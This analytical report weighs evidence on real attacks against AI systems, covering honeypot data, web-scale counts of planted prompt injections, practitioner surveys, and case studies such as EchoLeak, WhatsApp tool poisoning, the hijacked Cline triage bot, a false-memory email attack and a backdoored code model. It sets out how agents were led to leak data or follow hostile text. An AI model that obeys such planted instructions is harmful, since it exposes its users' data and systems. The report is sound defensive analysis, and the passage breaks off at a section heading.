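More than half of the prompts were sums. Many others asked the model to say hello, repeat a number or name itself. Elzer and colleagues class only 19 prompts, about one in 2,900, as toxic, including a request for a drug recipe.

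Nearly all the management requests were to download models, and they came from just 45 addresses. Over half of the download requests were for models that don't exist, probably to test whether the server would accept the command. Another 501 were for models altered to no longer refuse requests.

A small number of requests were clearly hostile. In 55 cases, the sender gave a file path in place of a model's name, and some of these paths pointed to stored cloud credentials or login keys. Other visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software. In 27 requests, the sender tried to rewrite a model's standing instructions to make it ask its users for money.

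Elzer and colleagues report attempts in nine of the ten categories in a widely used list of risks to language model applications. This shows how varied the attempts were, but a category counts even if only one request falls into it.

### Scanning and attack

Search engines such as Shodan and Censys catalogue devices connected to the internet by contacting huge numbers of addresses and checking what is running at each. A thief looking for a target can send an identical request. Elzer and colleagues consider any visit to an unadvertised decoy suspicious, but they warn against classing all such traffic as malicious.

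Later requests in a scan give a clearer indication of the sender's purpose. Zenity Labs, which also runs decoys, describes scanners that first check whether a service is live, then check which model it runs, and finally test what it can do. Counting open servers requires only the first step, so a sender who continues may be looking for free computing power.

Even an attempt to exploit a flaw doesn't prove criminal intent. The security company GreyNoise recorded a campaign that tried to make decoys contact outside addresses, a known way to confirm a flaw. The company concluded that the people behind the campaign were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

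Request totals also give the most weight to the most persistent visitors. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Danish decoy, 22% of all requests in the study, while the median visitor to a decoy sent two or three. The two simpler decoys received 203,303 requests and the two more realistic ones 87,584, but the simpler pair seems to have drawn more repeated requests from a similar number of addresses (1,799, compared with 1,859 for the realistic pair).

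Counting addresses avoids that problem, but one person can rent hundreds of them. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Zenity Labs says it spreads its decoys across cloud providers and regions to tell internet-wide scanning from targeted activity. An address that contacts every decoy is evidently scanning, but one that contacts a single decoy may belong to someone with a particular target or to a scanner that uses a different address for each visit.

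### Requests, sessions and campaigns

Elzer and colleagues compare their study with HIVE-AI, a honeypot that imitates five AI services at one site. The security companies Pillar Security and GreyNoise have also published counts. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports on decoys that Pillar Security ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and GreyNoise's counts cover October 2025 to January 2026.

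| Study | Length | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days | All requests to four decoys | 290,887 |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | "Attack requests" at one site | 16,682 |
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days | "Attack sessions" | 35,000 |
| GreyNoise | About four months | "Attack sessions" | 91,403 |

The daily averages are similar, at 866 requests per decoy in the Danish study, 834 requests for HIVE-AI and 875 sessions for Pillar. This is probably a coincidence, because a session can contain many requests. In the Danish software, a session ends when a visitor has sent no requests for 30 minutes. A program that sends a request every ten minutes for a day would therefore make 144 requests in one session, while a program that sends one every 40 minutes would make 36 requests in 36 sessions. A count of sessions would make the second program look 36 times as active as the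 first, although it sends a quarter as many requests.

Pillar's total of 35,000 sessions also combines the activity of several actors, according to Cohen and Fogel, although the article is about one group that resold access to other people's models. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to tools and databases.

GreyNoise's total depends even more on a few sources. Two addresses produced 80,469 of its sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. Whoever used them requested more than 73 models by name and asked harmless questions, apparently to find misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to paid services. One of the two is in the address block that Pillar links to the resellers. Pillar and GreyNoise may therefore have recorded some of the same people, so adding their totals would be a mistake.

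Open servers are still at risk. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on decoys that imitated a wider range of AI software. The attackers adapted their tools to the internals of each product, and some tried to run code on servers that connect models to tools. Wiz, Pillar and GreyNoise sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in reporting threats, but the Danish team has no such interest and also saw attempts to steal credentials. Even a tiny share of hostile traffic can matter to the owner of an open server, since a single successful request may be enough to steal a key.

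### How many model servers are open

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and many people have done this, deliberately or not. Published counts of open servers range from about 12,000 to 320,000.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) | Ollama servers without a login, February 2026 | 12,269 |
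| Shodan, cited by Elzer and colleagues | Ollama servers visible in 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | All Ollama servers seen in 362 days | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* | All Ollama servers seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) | Public services across 15 kinds of software | 320,102 |

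Most of the difference comes from the period and the range of software covered. A cumulative count includes servers that went offline months ago. It can also count one machine several times, because many home connections change their address. A computer that got a new address every month would appear as about ten servers in a 293-day scan. This double counting matters because SentinelLABS, working with Censys, found that 56% of the servers were on the networks of telecom companies, including consumer internet providers.

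Its scans recorded 36% of the servers only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all sightings. The size of that persistent group is a better estimate of how many servers an attacker could rely on, and it is much closer to the figures from Shodan and LeakIX. Any such count presumably includes some honeypots, since a good decoy looks like an open server.

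SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the servers advertise the ability to call tools, and takes this as a sign that they are connected to other software. But the label describes what the installed model can do, and doesn't show that the owner has connected the model to anything.

These scans account for some of the traffic that honeypots record. SentinelLABS and Censys made 7.23 million observations of real servers, and each involved unsolicited contact with a machine. A honeypot would have logged the same contact as reconnaissance.

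### Planted instructions on public web pages

Honeypots of this kind only record requests, so they can't measure indirect prompt injection. Researchers measure it by searching web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) describes a search of about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, such as commands to disregard earlier ones.

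The search produced 27,860 matches. The researchers rejected more than half, many of which were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight pages per million. The instructions were on 285 of 24.8 million websites, or one in 87,000.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure of 15,300 instructions, which includes results from Censys and Shodan. The researchers searched those two services specifically for matching pages, so the extra cases cannot be used to estimate how common planted instructions are. They are still useful for studying what the people who plant them want. The table covers all 15,387 cases, some of which belong to more than one category.

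| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting or disrupting the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting products, sources, reviews or job candidates | 1,521 | 139 |
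| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 instructions sought data, and nine of those asked for a system prompt. Even if all 13 came from Common Crawl, that would be about one per 92 million pages. Many of the disruptive instructions, which Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive, look like attempts to spoil the results of companies that copy websites without permission. A typical one tells the model to return random numbers. In Common Crawl, 81% of the instructions came from the websites' operators. Only 220 (1.8%) were in comments and similar user posts, where an outsider could plant text on somebody else's website.

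To measure how often models follow instructions planted in web pages, the team ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from an article, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

If a company's agent read 10,000 randomly chosen pages a day, and eight pages per million contained planted instructions, it would meet one about every 12 days. If it obeyed 1% of the time, it would follow planted instructions roughly once every three years, and the most likely result would be a spoiled summary. But neither agents nor attackers choose pages at random. Someone who wants to mislead a recruiter's assistant, for example, puts the instructions in a CV, which no public archive would contain.

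Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away. One website sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few crude attempts to steal data. It found some commands to delete a user's files, which it thought were unlikely to work.

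Google also reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers these results and similar ones from the security company Forcepoint, and describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. That description exaggerates how common the traps are, since only eight pages in a million contain them, and website owners set most of those against scrapers.

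Microsoft reported in February 2026 that the links behind some companies' "summarise with AI" buttons include a hidden request for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, it found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all ordinary businesses looking for customers. Microsoft's figures don't show what share of all such links the prompts it found represent.

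All these searches can miss well-made attacks. Khodayari and colleagues could find only text that contained one of their phrases. A planted sentence that politely asks an assistant to include a customer's account number in its reply might contain none of those phrases. The search probably undercounts theft more than pranks, because a thief has more reason to avoid obvious wording.

### What organisations report

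Surveys can cover private systems that outsiders cannot scan. In an early study from 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The interviews showed how these organisations thought about the problem, but the sample was too small to estimate how often attacks occur.

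*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers. Every type of attack it considered was possible against some of the practitioners' systems. However, researchers often assumed that attackers had information that outsiders rarely have.

Three surveys from 2025 asked about actual incidents and got very different answers.

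| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and the Ponemon Institute | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders | 32% reported an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the past year |
| HiddenLayer | 250 IT decision-makers | 74% said they definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024 |

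Random sampling error can't explain a range from 13% to 74%, since for a random sample of 302 people it would be about five percentage points either way. Differences in the questions matter much more, because an attempted attack may not lead to a breach, and "AI breach" could mean anything from a stolen model to an employee pasting a secret into a chatbot. IBM's sample included only organisations that had already had a data breach, so its 13% can't be applied to companies in general.

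The sponsors also have an interest in the results. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models, IBM sells security services, and Gartner sells advice to the kind of people it surveyed. People who have had an incident, or worry about one, may be more willing to answer such a survey, though others may keep quiet. In HiddenLayer's survey, 45% said their company had chosen not to report an AI security incident because of the possible damage to its reputation.

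In IBM's survey, 8% of organisations didn't know whether anyone had compromised their AI systems. Of the organisations that reported an AI breach, 97% said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. This fits the honeypot evidence that intruders look for unsecured systems, though the 97% figure comes from only about 78 organisations.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry heard the results of another survey of practitioners and remarked that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) developed this observation in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, arguing that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, and that simple tricks usually take fewer than the mathematical attacks common in research papers.

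Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then studied a phishing detector that a security company was using commercially. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks.

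In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker paid by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, but research papers usually measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

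Commercial systems also contain more than a model. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, and the first ones blocked high-volume activity such as repeated test queries. An attacker had to pass every layer and didn't get an immediate answer. Such defences may help to explain why laboratory attacks work less well in practice. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on the image classifiers of real cloud services and found them less effective than papers had claimed, partly because of common mistakes in earlier experiments.

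The newer field data are consistent with the argument. Visitors to the Danish decoys tried default settings, known software flaws and guesses at file paths. Of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, 95% follow one of 54 templates, so most of the people who wrote them seem to have copied a standard phrase with small changes.

But neither kind of data could easily reveal a gradient attack. Attackers calculate gradients on their own copy of a model, where no honeypot can observe them. A honeypot receives only the finished input, and one without a model can't show whether that input would have worked. The study of the phishing detector covered only pages that the detector was unsure about. It would have missed a highly successful adversarial example, which would make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless.

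Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. Later papers have repeated it without adding much evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to avoid detection. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

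Collections of supposedly real attacks need the same scrutiny. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from MITRE's catalogue. In some of them, academics had attacked real products without malicious intent, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them. Such cases shouldn't count towards an estimate of how often criminals attack AI systems.

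The argument was about the effort an attack takes, which has changed since 2022. Attacking a language model with ordinary sentences requires no gradients, so low-effort attacks now work against a much larger class of systems. Google expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, because hijacked AI agents can do more for attackers, who can also use agents to automate their own work.

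### Attacks that leave no public record

A decoy server attracts people who search the internet for open servers. It does not record attacks by someone who uses a company's stolen API key with a commercial provider, an employee who misuses legitimate access, or a stranger who sends a hostile email to one chosen assistant. The companies that run the attacked systems have the relevant logs and decide what to publish.

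Careful intruders may also recognise a decoy and leave. The Danish decoys received 1,536 requests to reverse a string of characters, nearly all different. A real model can at least attempt this, but a decoy with prepared answers can't, so the task is a quick way to tell them apart. Anyone who used it that way would have left without revealing what they planned to do with a working model. The low number of toxic prompts is therefore good evidence about the first few minutes of a visit, but weaker evidence about what people do with a server they believe to be real.

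Selection also affects what security companies publish, since a named campaign gets more attention than a month with few attacks. A provider could correct much of this bias by reporting, for a fixed period, how many requests and documents its models processed, how many its detectors flagged, and how many in random samples of the flagged and unflagged items were hostile. The unflagged sample matters most because it would give an estimate of the attacks that the detectors missed.

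## Reported cases of hostile content hijacking AI products

Outsiders learn about attacks on finished products mainly from individual cases. A case report can show that an attack is possible in a product people use, with its real permissions and defences. But researchers choose promising targets, keep trying until something works, and rarely write up the products that withstood their attacks, so case reports can't show how often an attack happens.

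SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A detection may be a false alarm, a test or a failed attempt, so the rise doesn't show how many products carried out an attacker's instructions.

Five cases have enough published detail to compare. Four are researchers' demonstrations, with no known victims. In the fifth, an unknown intruder pushed unwanted software to users of a coding tool, probably through an AI bot that followed planted instructions.

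### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using material it retrieves from a customer's emails and documents. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could use a single email to extract anything in Copilot's context, the material loaded for its current task. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as a "zero-click" vulnerability because the attack didn't require the victim to do anything in particular. Presumably Copilot only had to retrieve the hostile email along with other material.

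EchoLeak sent data out of Copilot inside a web address. The software developer Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks that had already worked on a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into a link and the attacker receives it when someone clicks. EchoLeak did not need the click. Aim Labs had built it to beat Copilot's defences, and it got past several in a row. According to Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, these included Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions and its removal of suspicious links.

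Microsoft finished patching the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that customers didn't have to install anything to get the fix. Microsoft says no attacker reached customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, but outsiders can't check the company records behind that claim. The flaw stayed open for about four months after Aim Labs reported it.

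### A tool that changed after the user approved it

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a program called an MCP server offer tools to a model. Each tool has a written description that goes into the model's prompt to explain when to use the tool, so whoever runs the server can put their own text into the prompt.

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected an agent to a WhatsApp account, where it could read and send messages, and to a second server, which they ran as the attacker. The second server offered a harmless tool when the user approved it, then switched to a hostile description the next time it started. Even if the agent never called the tool, the description led it to redirect the user's next outgoing message to the attacker, along with the chat history it had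 loaded.

The agent still asked for confirmation before it sent the message, but the window showed only an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, with the stolen chats out of view. A user who scrolled sideways would have seen them, and a developer can redesign a window that hides what the user is approving, so SmarterArticles goes too far in concluding that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant. Progress on such redesigns has been slow. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's example was the confirmation window in Cursor, a popular AI code editor. In July 2026, about 15 months later, the security company Adversa AI found that attackers could still push a dangerous command out of view in a Cursor confirmation window, according to its *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026).

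In a follow-up experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer used no hostile server. They sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions, and the agent leaked the victim's contacts. This version took more work because the instructions had to fit the context in which the agent would read them, and models may also give less weight to a tool's results than to its description.

The previous week, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation company Zapier and Cursor among those susceptible to hostile tool descriptions. Invariant Labs reports no harm to real users, and its post on the WhatsApp experiments includes no response from a vendor. The post also promotes the company's own security product for agents, but it describes the experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them.

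### The bot that sorted Cline's bug reports

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. In December 2025, its developers added a bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports and requests on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report or request. The bot could read the code, reply to reports and run commands on the temporary machine that hosted it.

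The bot couldn't change Cline's code or publish a release, but the machine it ran on shared a store of temporary files with the software that prepares Cline's nightly releases. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that someone who planted instructions in a report's title could have used the bot to tamper with those files, then stolen the publishing keys when the release software loaded the files. The nightly keys could also publish ordinary releases.

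The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times. After getting no substantive reply, he published it on 9 February in *Clinejection*, under the name adnanthekhan. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry from which developers install the command-line version. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have working keys. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied that it had revoked every old key. On 17 February, an intruder used the npm key that Cline had failed to delete to publish a release that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

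The altered release stayed up for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. The figure is plausible, since a report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives Cline about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. The blog post's title implies that each download was a separate machine, but automated systems often download a package again each time they build a program.

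The evidence that the intruder got the key by planting text for the bot is strong but indirect, though the blog post also treats this as settled. Khan had found signs of tampering in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public, and considers the bot the most obvious way in, though not the only possible one. Cline describes how an attacker could have used the bot but doesn't show the planted text.

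Cline found no sign that the intruder took users' data. It says OpenClaw is legitimate software that poses no security risk, but this understates the problem somewhat, since OpenClaw can act on a computer and these users hadn't asked for it. The intruder could also have used the same key to deliver malware. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm keys, and says any future bot of this kind will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands.

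Other coding tools have had flaws similar to Cline's. In December 2025, Rein Daelman of Aikido Security showed that a report filed with Google's Gemini CLI project could make an AI agent leak the project's access keys, and Google fixed the problem within four days, according to SmarterArticles. Adversa AI's digest describes a July 2026 finding that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, rewrite its own settings and start a tool server under the attacker's control. Amazon fixed the flaw. Both attacks were demonstrations.

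### A false memory from one email

Four teams published research on agent security within about ten days in July 2026. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent memory, has the strongest evidence of the four because it repeated its attack across many test cases and several agents. The agents, including OpenClaw, could read an inbox and keep notes between conversations. The attacker sent one email and got no feedback. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved a false note, gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it in a new conversation.

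OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 failed this test in 49 of 56 cases when it checked the inbox on a schedule, and in 42 when the user asked it to check. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 failed in 40 cases on a schedule and 27 on request. Attacks that simply told the agent to save something in secret never succeeded against either model. To get the results above, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write the emails by having it practice on an imitation agent, so a casual attacker couldn't easily have matched them in July.

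They also tested a more careful user, who asked the agent to list what it had checked and done. Complete successes against OpenClaw fell from 42 cases to one, but the agent still saved the false note in 38 cases. The request made the attack visible without preventing it, so the user would have had to read the list, recognise the note as false and delete it.

The researchers controlled the inboxes, so no real user was harmed. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that the emails also got through normal spam filters, and mentions no response from the agents' developers.

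Businesses already use a simpler method to plant memories in AI assistants, through the "summarise with AI" links that Microsoft (2026) found. This isn't theft, and the user has to click a button first, but it shows that people outside security research see a benefit in writing to an assistant's memory.

Two of the other July findings concerned changes to models and their tools rather than hostile input. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep spent about an hour and less than £75 retraining an open-weight model on ten tainted examples, after which it wrote code with a hidden security hole. An attacker using this method alters the model before anyone uses it. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link assistants to services such as Gmail, and found that 931 changed in six weeks and that vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. It didn't report an attack,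 but with changes this frequent, a hostile one like that in the WhatsApp experiment could easily pass for routine maintenance.

Adversa AI writes that all four teams published working exploits and that every attack got in through content the agent read, but that description fits only the memory attack.

### A forged click and a disputed fix

The remaining July finding concerns Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude act in a user's browser. Among other things, it can read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The extension starts one of nine fixed tasks when the user clicks a certain button on Anthropic's website, but it doesn't check that a person made the click. The security company Manifold Security showed that another extension with access to that site can fake the click.

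By default, Claude still asks the user to approve the task. If the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode, the task runs silently. Manifold rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic one. Manifold showed that a forged click can start a task, but to steal data, an attacker would also need a way to collect what Claude reads.

Manifold also reported that the extension can open with all permission checks switched off if the address of its side panel includes a particular setting.

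According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the two reports within a day, then closed them. It said it was already tracking the cause of the forged click under an earlier report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It argued that only the extension itself can use the permission setting, for tasks the user has already told Claude to run unattended. Manifold replied that a future bug could expose the setting to an attacker, who could then combine it with a forged click to read an account without approval.

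Anthropic's argument about the setting reasonably describes the product at the time, since Manifold had no way to use it remotely. Its position on the click is weaker. Anthropic accepted that the underlying problem was real and had already limited outside callers to the nine tasks, which is a substantial improvement. But it marked the internal report as resolved before 9 June, and The Hacker News found the same code in the version available in July. There was no patch as of 14 July. The account mentions no victims.

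The problem isn't specific to Anthropic. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes a September demonstration in which one browser extension could take over AI features in five products, including Chrome and Edge. In some tests, the extension could access files, sensors and browser data.

In April 2026, OX Security reported what it considered a systemic flaw at the core of MCP, and Anthropic, which created the protocol, replied that the behaviour was intentional, according to SmarterArticles. If it is a flaw, Anthropic has to change the protocol; otherwise, the people who build and install MCP servers have to guard against misuse. Changing the protocol would protect more people, because many who install a server can't judge whether it is safe, but it could also break tools that rely on the present design.

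Severity scores don't settle such disputes because they estimate how bad an attack would be and how easily it would work, but not whether anyone will try it. EchoLeak scored 9.3 and has no known victims. Cline ignored a private report for over five weeks, and an intruder then used a stolen key.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In June 2025, Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties of a system: it can read private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with outsiders. The three properties in Meta's Rule of Two are similar. In three of the five cases, the system had all of Willison's properties.

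| Case | Private data | Untrusted input | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Material in Copilot's context | An email | A web address containing the data |
| WhatsApp agent | Chats and contacts | A tool description or a message | WhatsApp itself |
| Cline's bot | Publishing keys, through shared files | The title of a report | Commands the bot could run |
| False memory | Not needed | An email | Not needed |
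| Claude for Chrome | Gmail, Google Docs and calendar | A forged click, with no text | None demonstrated |

In the first three cases, removing any one of these would probably have prevented the theft. Cline's developers may have thought they had done so, because the bot had limited permissions, but they overlooked the shared files, which gave it an indirect route to the keys. An operator applying Willison's test therefore has to consider everything the agent can reach through other software, as well as its listed permissions.

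The memory attack doesn't fit, because it is meant to change what the agent later does for its own user. An assistant that can't send anything out could still recommend the wrong supplier or give bad medical advice because of a false note. The forged click doesn't fit either. Manifold classes it as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker supplies no instructions and can only choose from Anthropic's own list. It is closer to the original confused deputy problem, which involved no language model.

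Chu offers a broader explanation, tracing every tool-level attack in the survey to "principal trust inversion", which means roughly that the agent gives an outsider the authority of the person it works for. This explanation covers the forged click and the false memory as well as the three thefts. The survey mostly left out vendor advisories and red-team reports, where many cases like these first appear, so the fit is some evidence that the explanation holds beyond the academic literature. However, the explanation is general enough to fit almost any attack on an agent, and it is less useful to an operator in practice than Willison's list.

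Some incidents involve AI tools but no hostile content. Adversa AI lists a flaw in OpenAI's agent builder for ChatGPT that let an attacker use one phishing link to create an agent with the victim's connections and no approval step. The link exploited an ordinary website weakness and didn't require tricking a model.

This group also includes the largest theft connected with an AI tool, in which thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves infected engineers' computers, in one case through a coding test for a fictitious job, and then used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take over two developers' systems. Nothing in the account suggests that planted text hijacked the tool. The thieves already controlled an employee's computer, so they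 may have been able to give the tool instructions directly.

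## Reported cases of open endpoints, stolen keys and misused access rights

An attacker with an open endpoint or a stolen key doesn't need hostile content to misuse an AI system, because the system treats them as an authorized user. Most reports of these cases come from the company that was attacked, the company that found the flaw, or a company that sells protection.

### An internal assistant with 22 open endpoints

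McKinsey's consultants use an AI platform called Lilli to search the firm's research and ask questions about it. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at Lilli without giving the agent a login. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for over 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no authentication.

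One of the open endpoints saved users' searches in a database. It was vulnerable to SQL injection in an unusual place, because Lilli's developers had protected the values that users typed but not the names of the fields that held them. The agent tried different field names and learned from the database's error messages. CodeWall says the agent had "full read and write access to the entire production database" within two hours. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the attack used $20 worth of tokens. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the site that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

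The same database held Lilli's system prompts, so an intruder could have rewritten the assistant's instructions for every consultant without changing its code, for example to skew its financial advice. Nobody has reported that this happened.

CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey told The Stack that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised third party accessed client data or confidential client information.

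It is less clear how much CodeWall's agent saw. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between what its agent could reach, what it opened and what it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its figures.

| CodeWall's figure | What is uncertain |
|---|---|
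| 46.5 million chat messages | Whether the agent read many of them or only counted them |
| 728,000 files | Whether it could open them: a person close to McKinsey said the files were stored separately and "never at risk", according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* |
| 57,000 user accounts | Why there are more accounts than the 43,000 employees CodeWall mentions; some may belong to former staff |
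| 95 model configurations | How many were system prompts, and whether the agent tested its ability to change one |

The message count is plausible. CodeWall says Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. Three years at that rate would produce 18 million prompts, or 36 million messages with one reply to each, and the database may also store intermediate steps. But a single query can count the rows in a table, so a correct total doesn't show that anyone read the messages. Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication, which makes outright invention unlikely but doesn't mean McKinsey endorsed every number.

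Authentication on every endpoint would have stopped this agent, which had no login. It would not have removed the database flaw, so a thief with one consultant's password might still have been able to exploit it. If McKinsey had denied the endpoint's database account permission to change system prompts, an attacker could not have used the flaw to alter them. An endpoint that saves searches needs permission to add search records, but not to change system prompts.

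Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes three Sears Home Services databases that had no password, so anyone who came across them could open them. They contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI chatbots and voice agents. The researcher Jeremiah Fowler found and reported the databases.

### One secret for every customer

Large companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests such as password resets. Employees can send requests to its chatbot from other programs, including Slack. ServiceNow then has to verify that the message comes from a trusted program and identify the employee who sent it.

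*AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) describes two faulty identity checks in some connections to ServiceNow's AI agents. Programs identified themselves with a fixed secret, but ServiceNow had used the same secret for every customer. It also accepted an email address as proof of an employee's identity. Anyone with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator. AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, named it BodySnatcher.

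The AI agents made the impersonation much more dangerous. The ordinary chatbot could perform only a fixed set of tasks, but one of ServiceNow's ready-made agents could create records in any database table. An impostor could have told it to create a new account with full administrator rights. ServiceNow's authorisation check would have allowed this because it would have checked the rights of the impersonated administrator instead of the impostor's. Even without an agent, an impostor could have contacted a company's human support staff while posing as a colleague, as *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) describes.

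AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later, before the public disclosure in January 2026. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), includes ServiceNow's own severity rating of 9.3 out of 10 and a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that it knew of no exploitation. ServiceNow also said it knew of none. This is evidence against exploitation, but not proof, because an impostor's actions would probably have looked like those of the real administrator.

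AppOmni's Aaron Costello says that requiring a second proof of identity to link an account, such as a code from an app, would have stopped the attack. A different secret for each customer would have limited a leak to one company. ServiceNow replaced the secrets and removed the powerful agent, which makes impersonation harder and limits what an impostor could do.

### The trade in stolen model access

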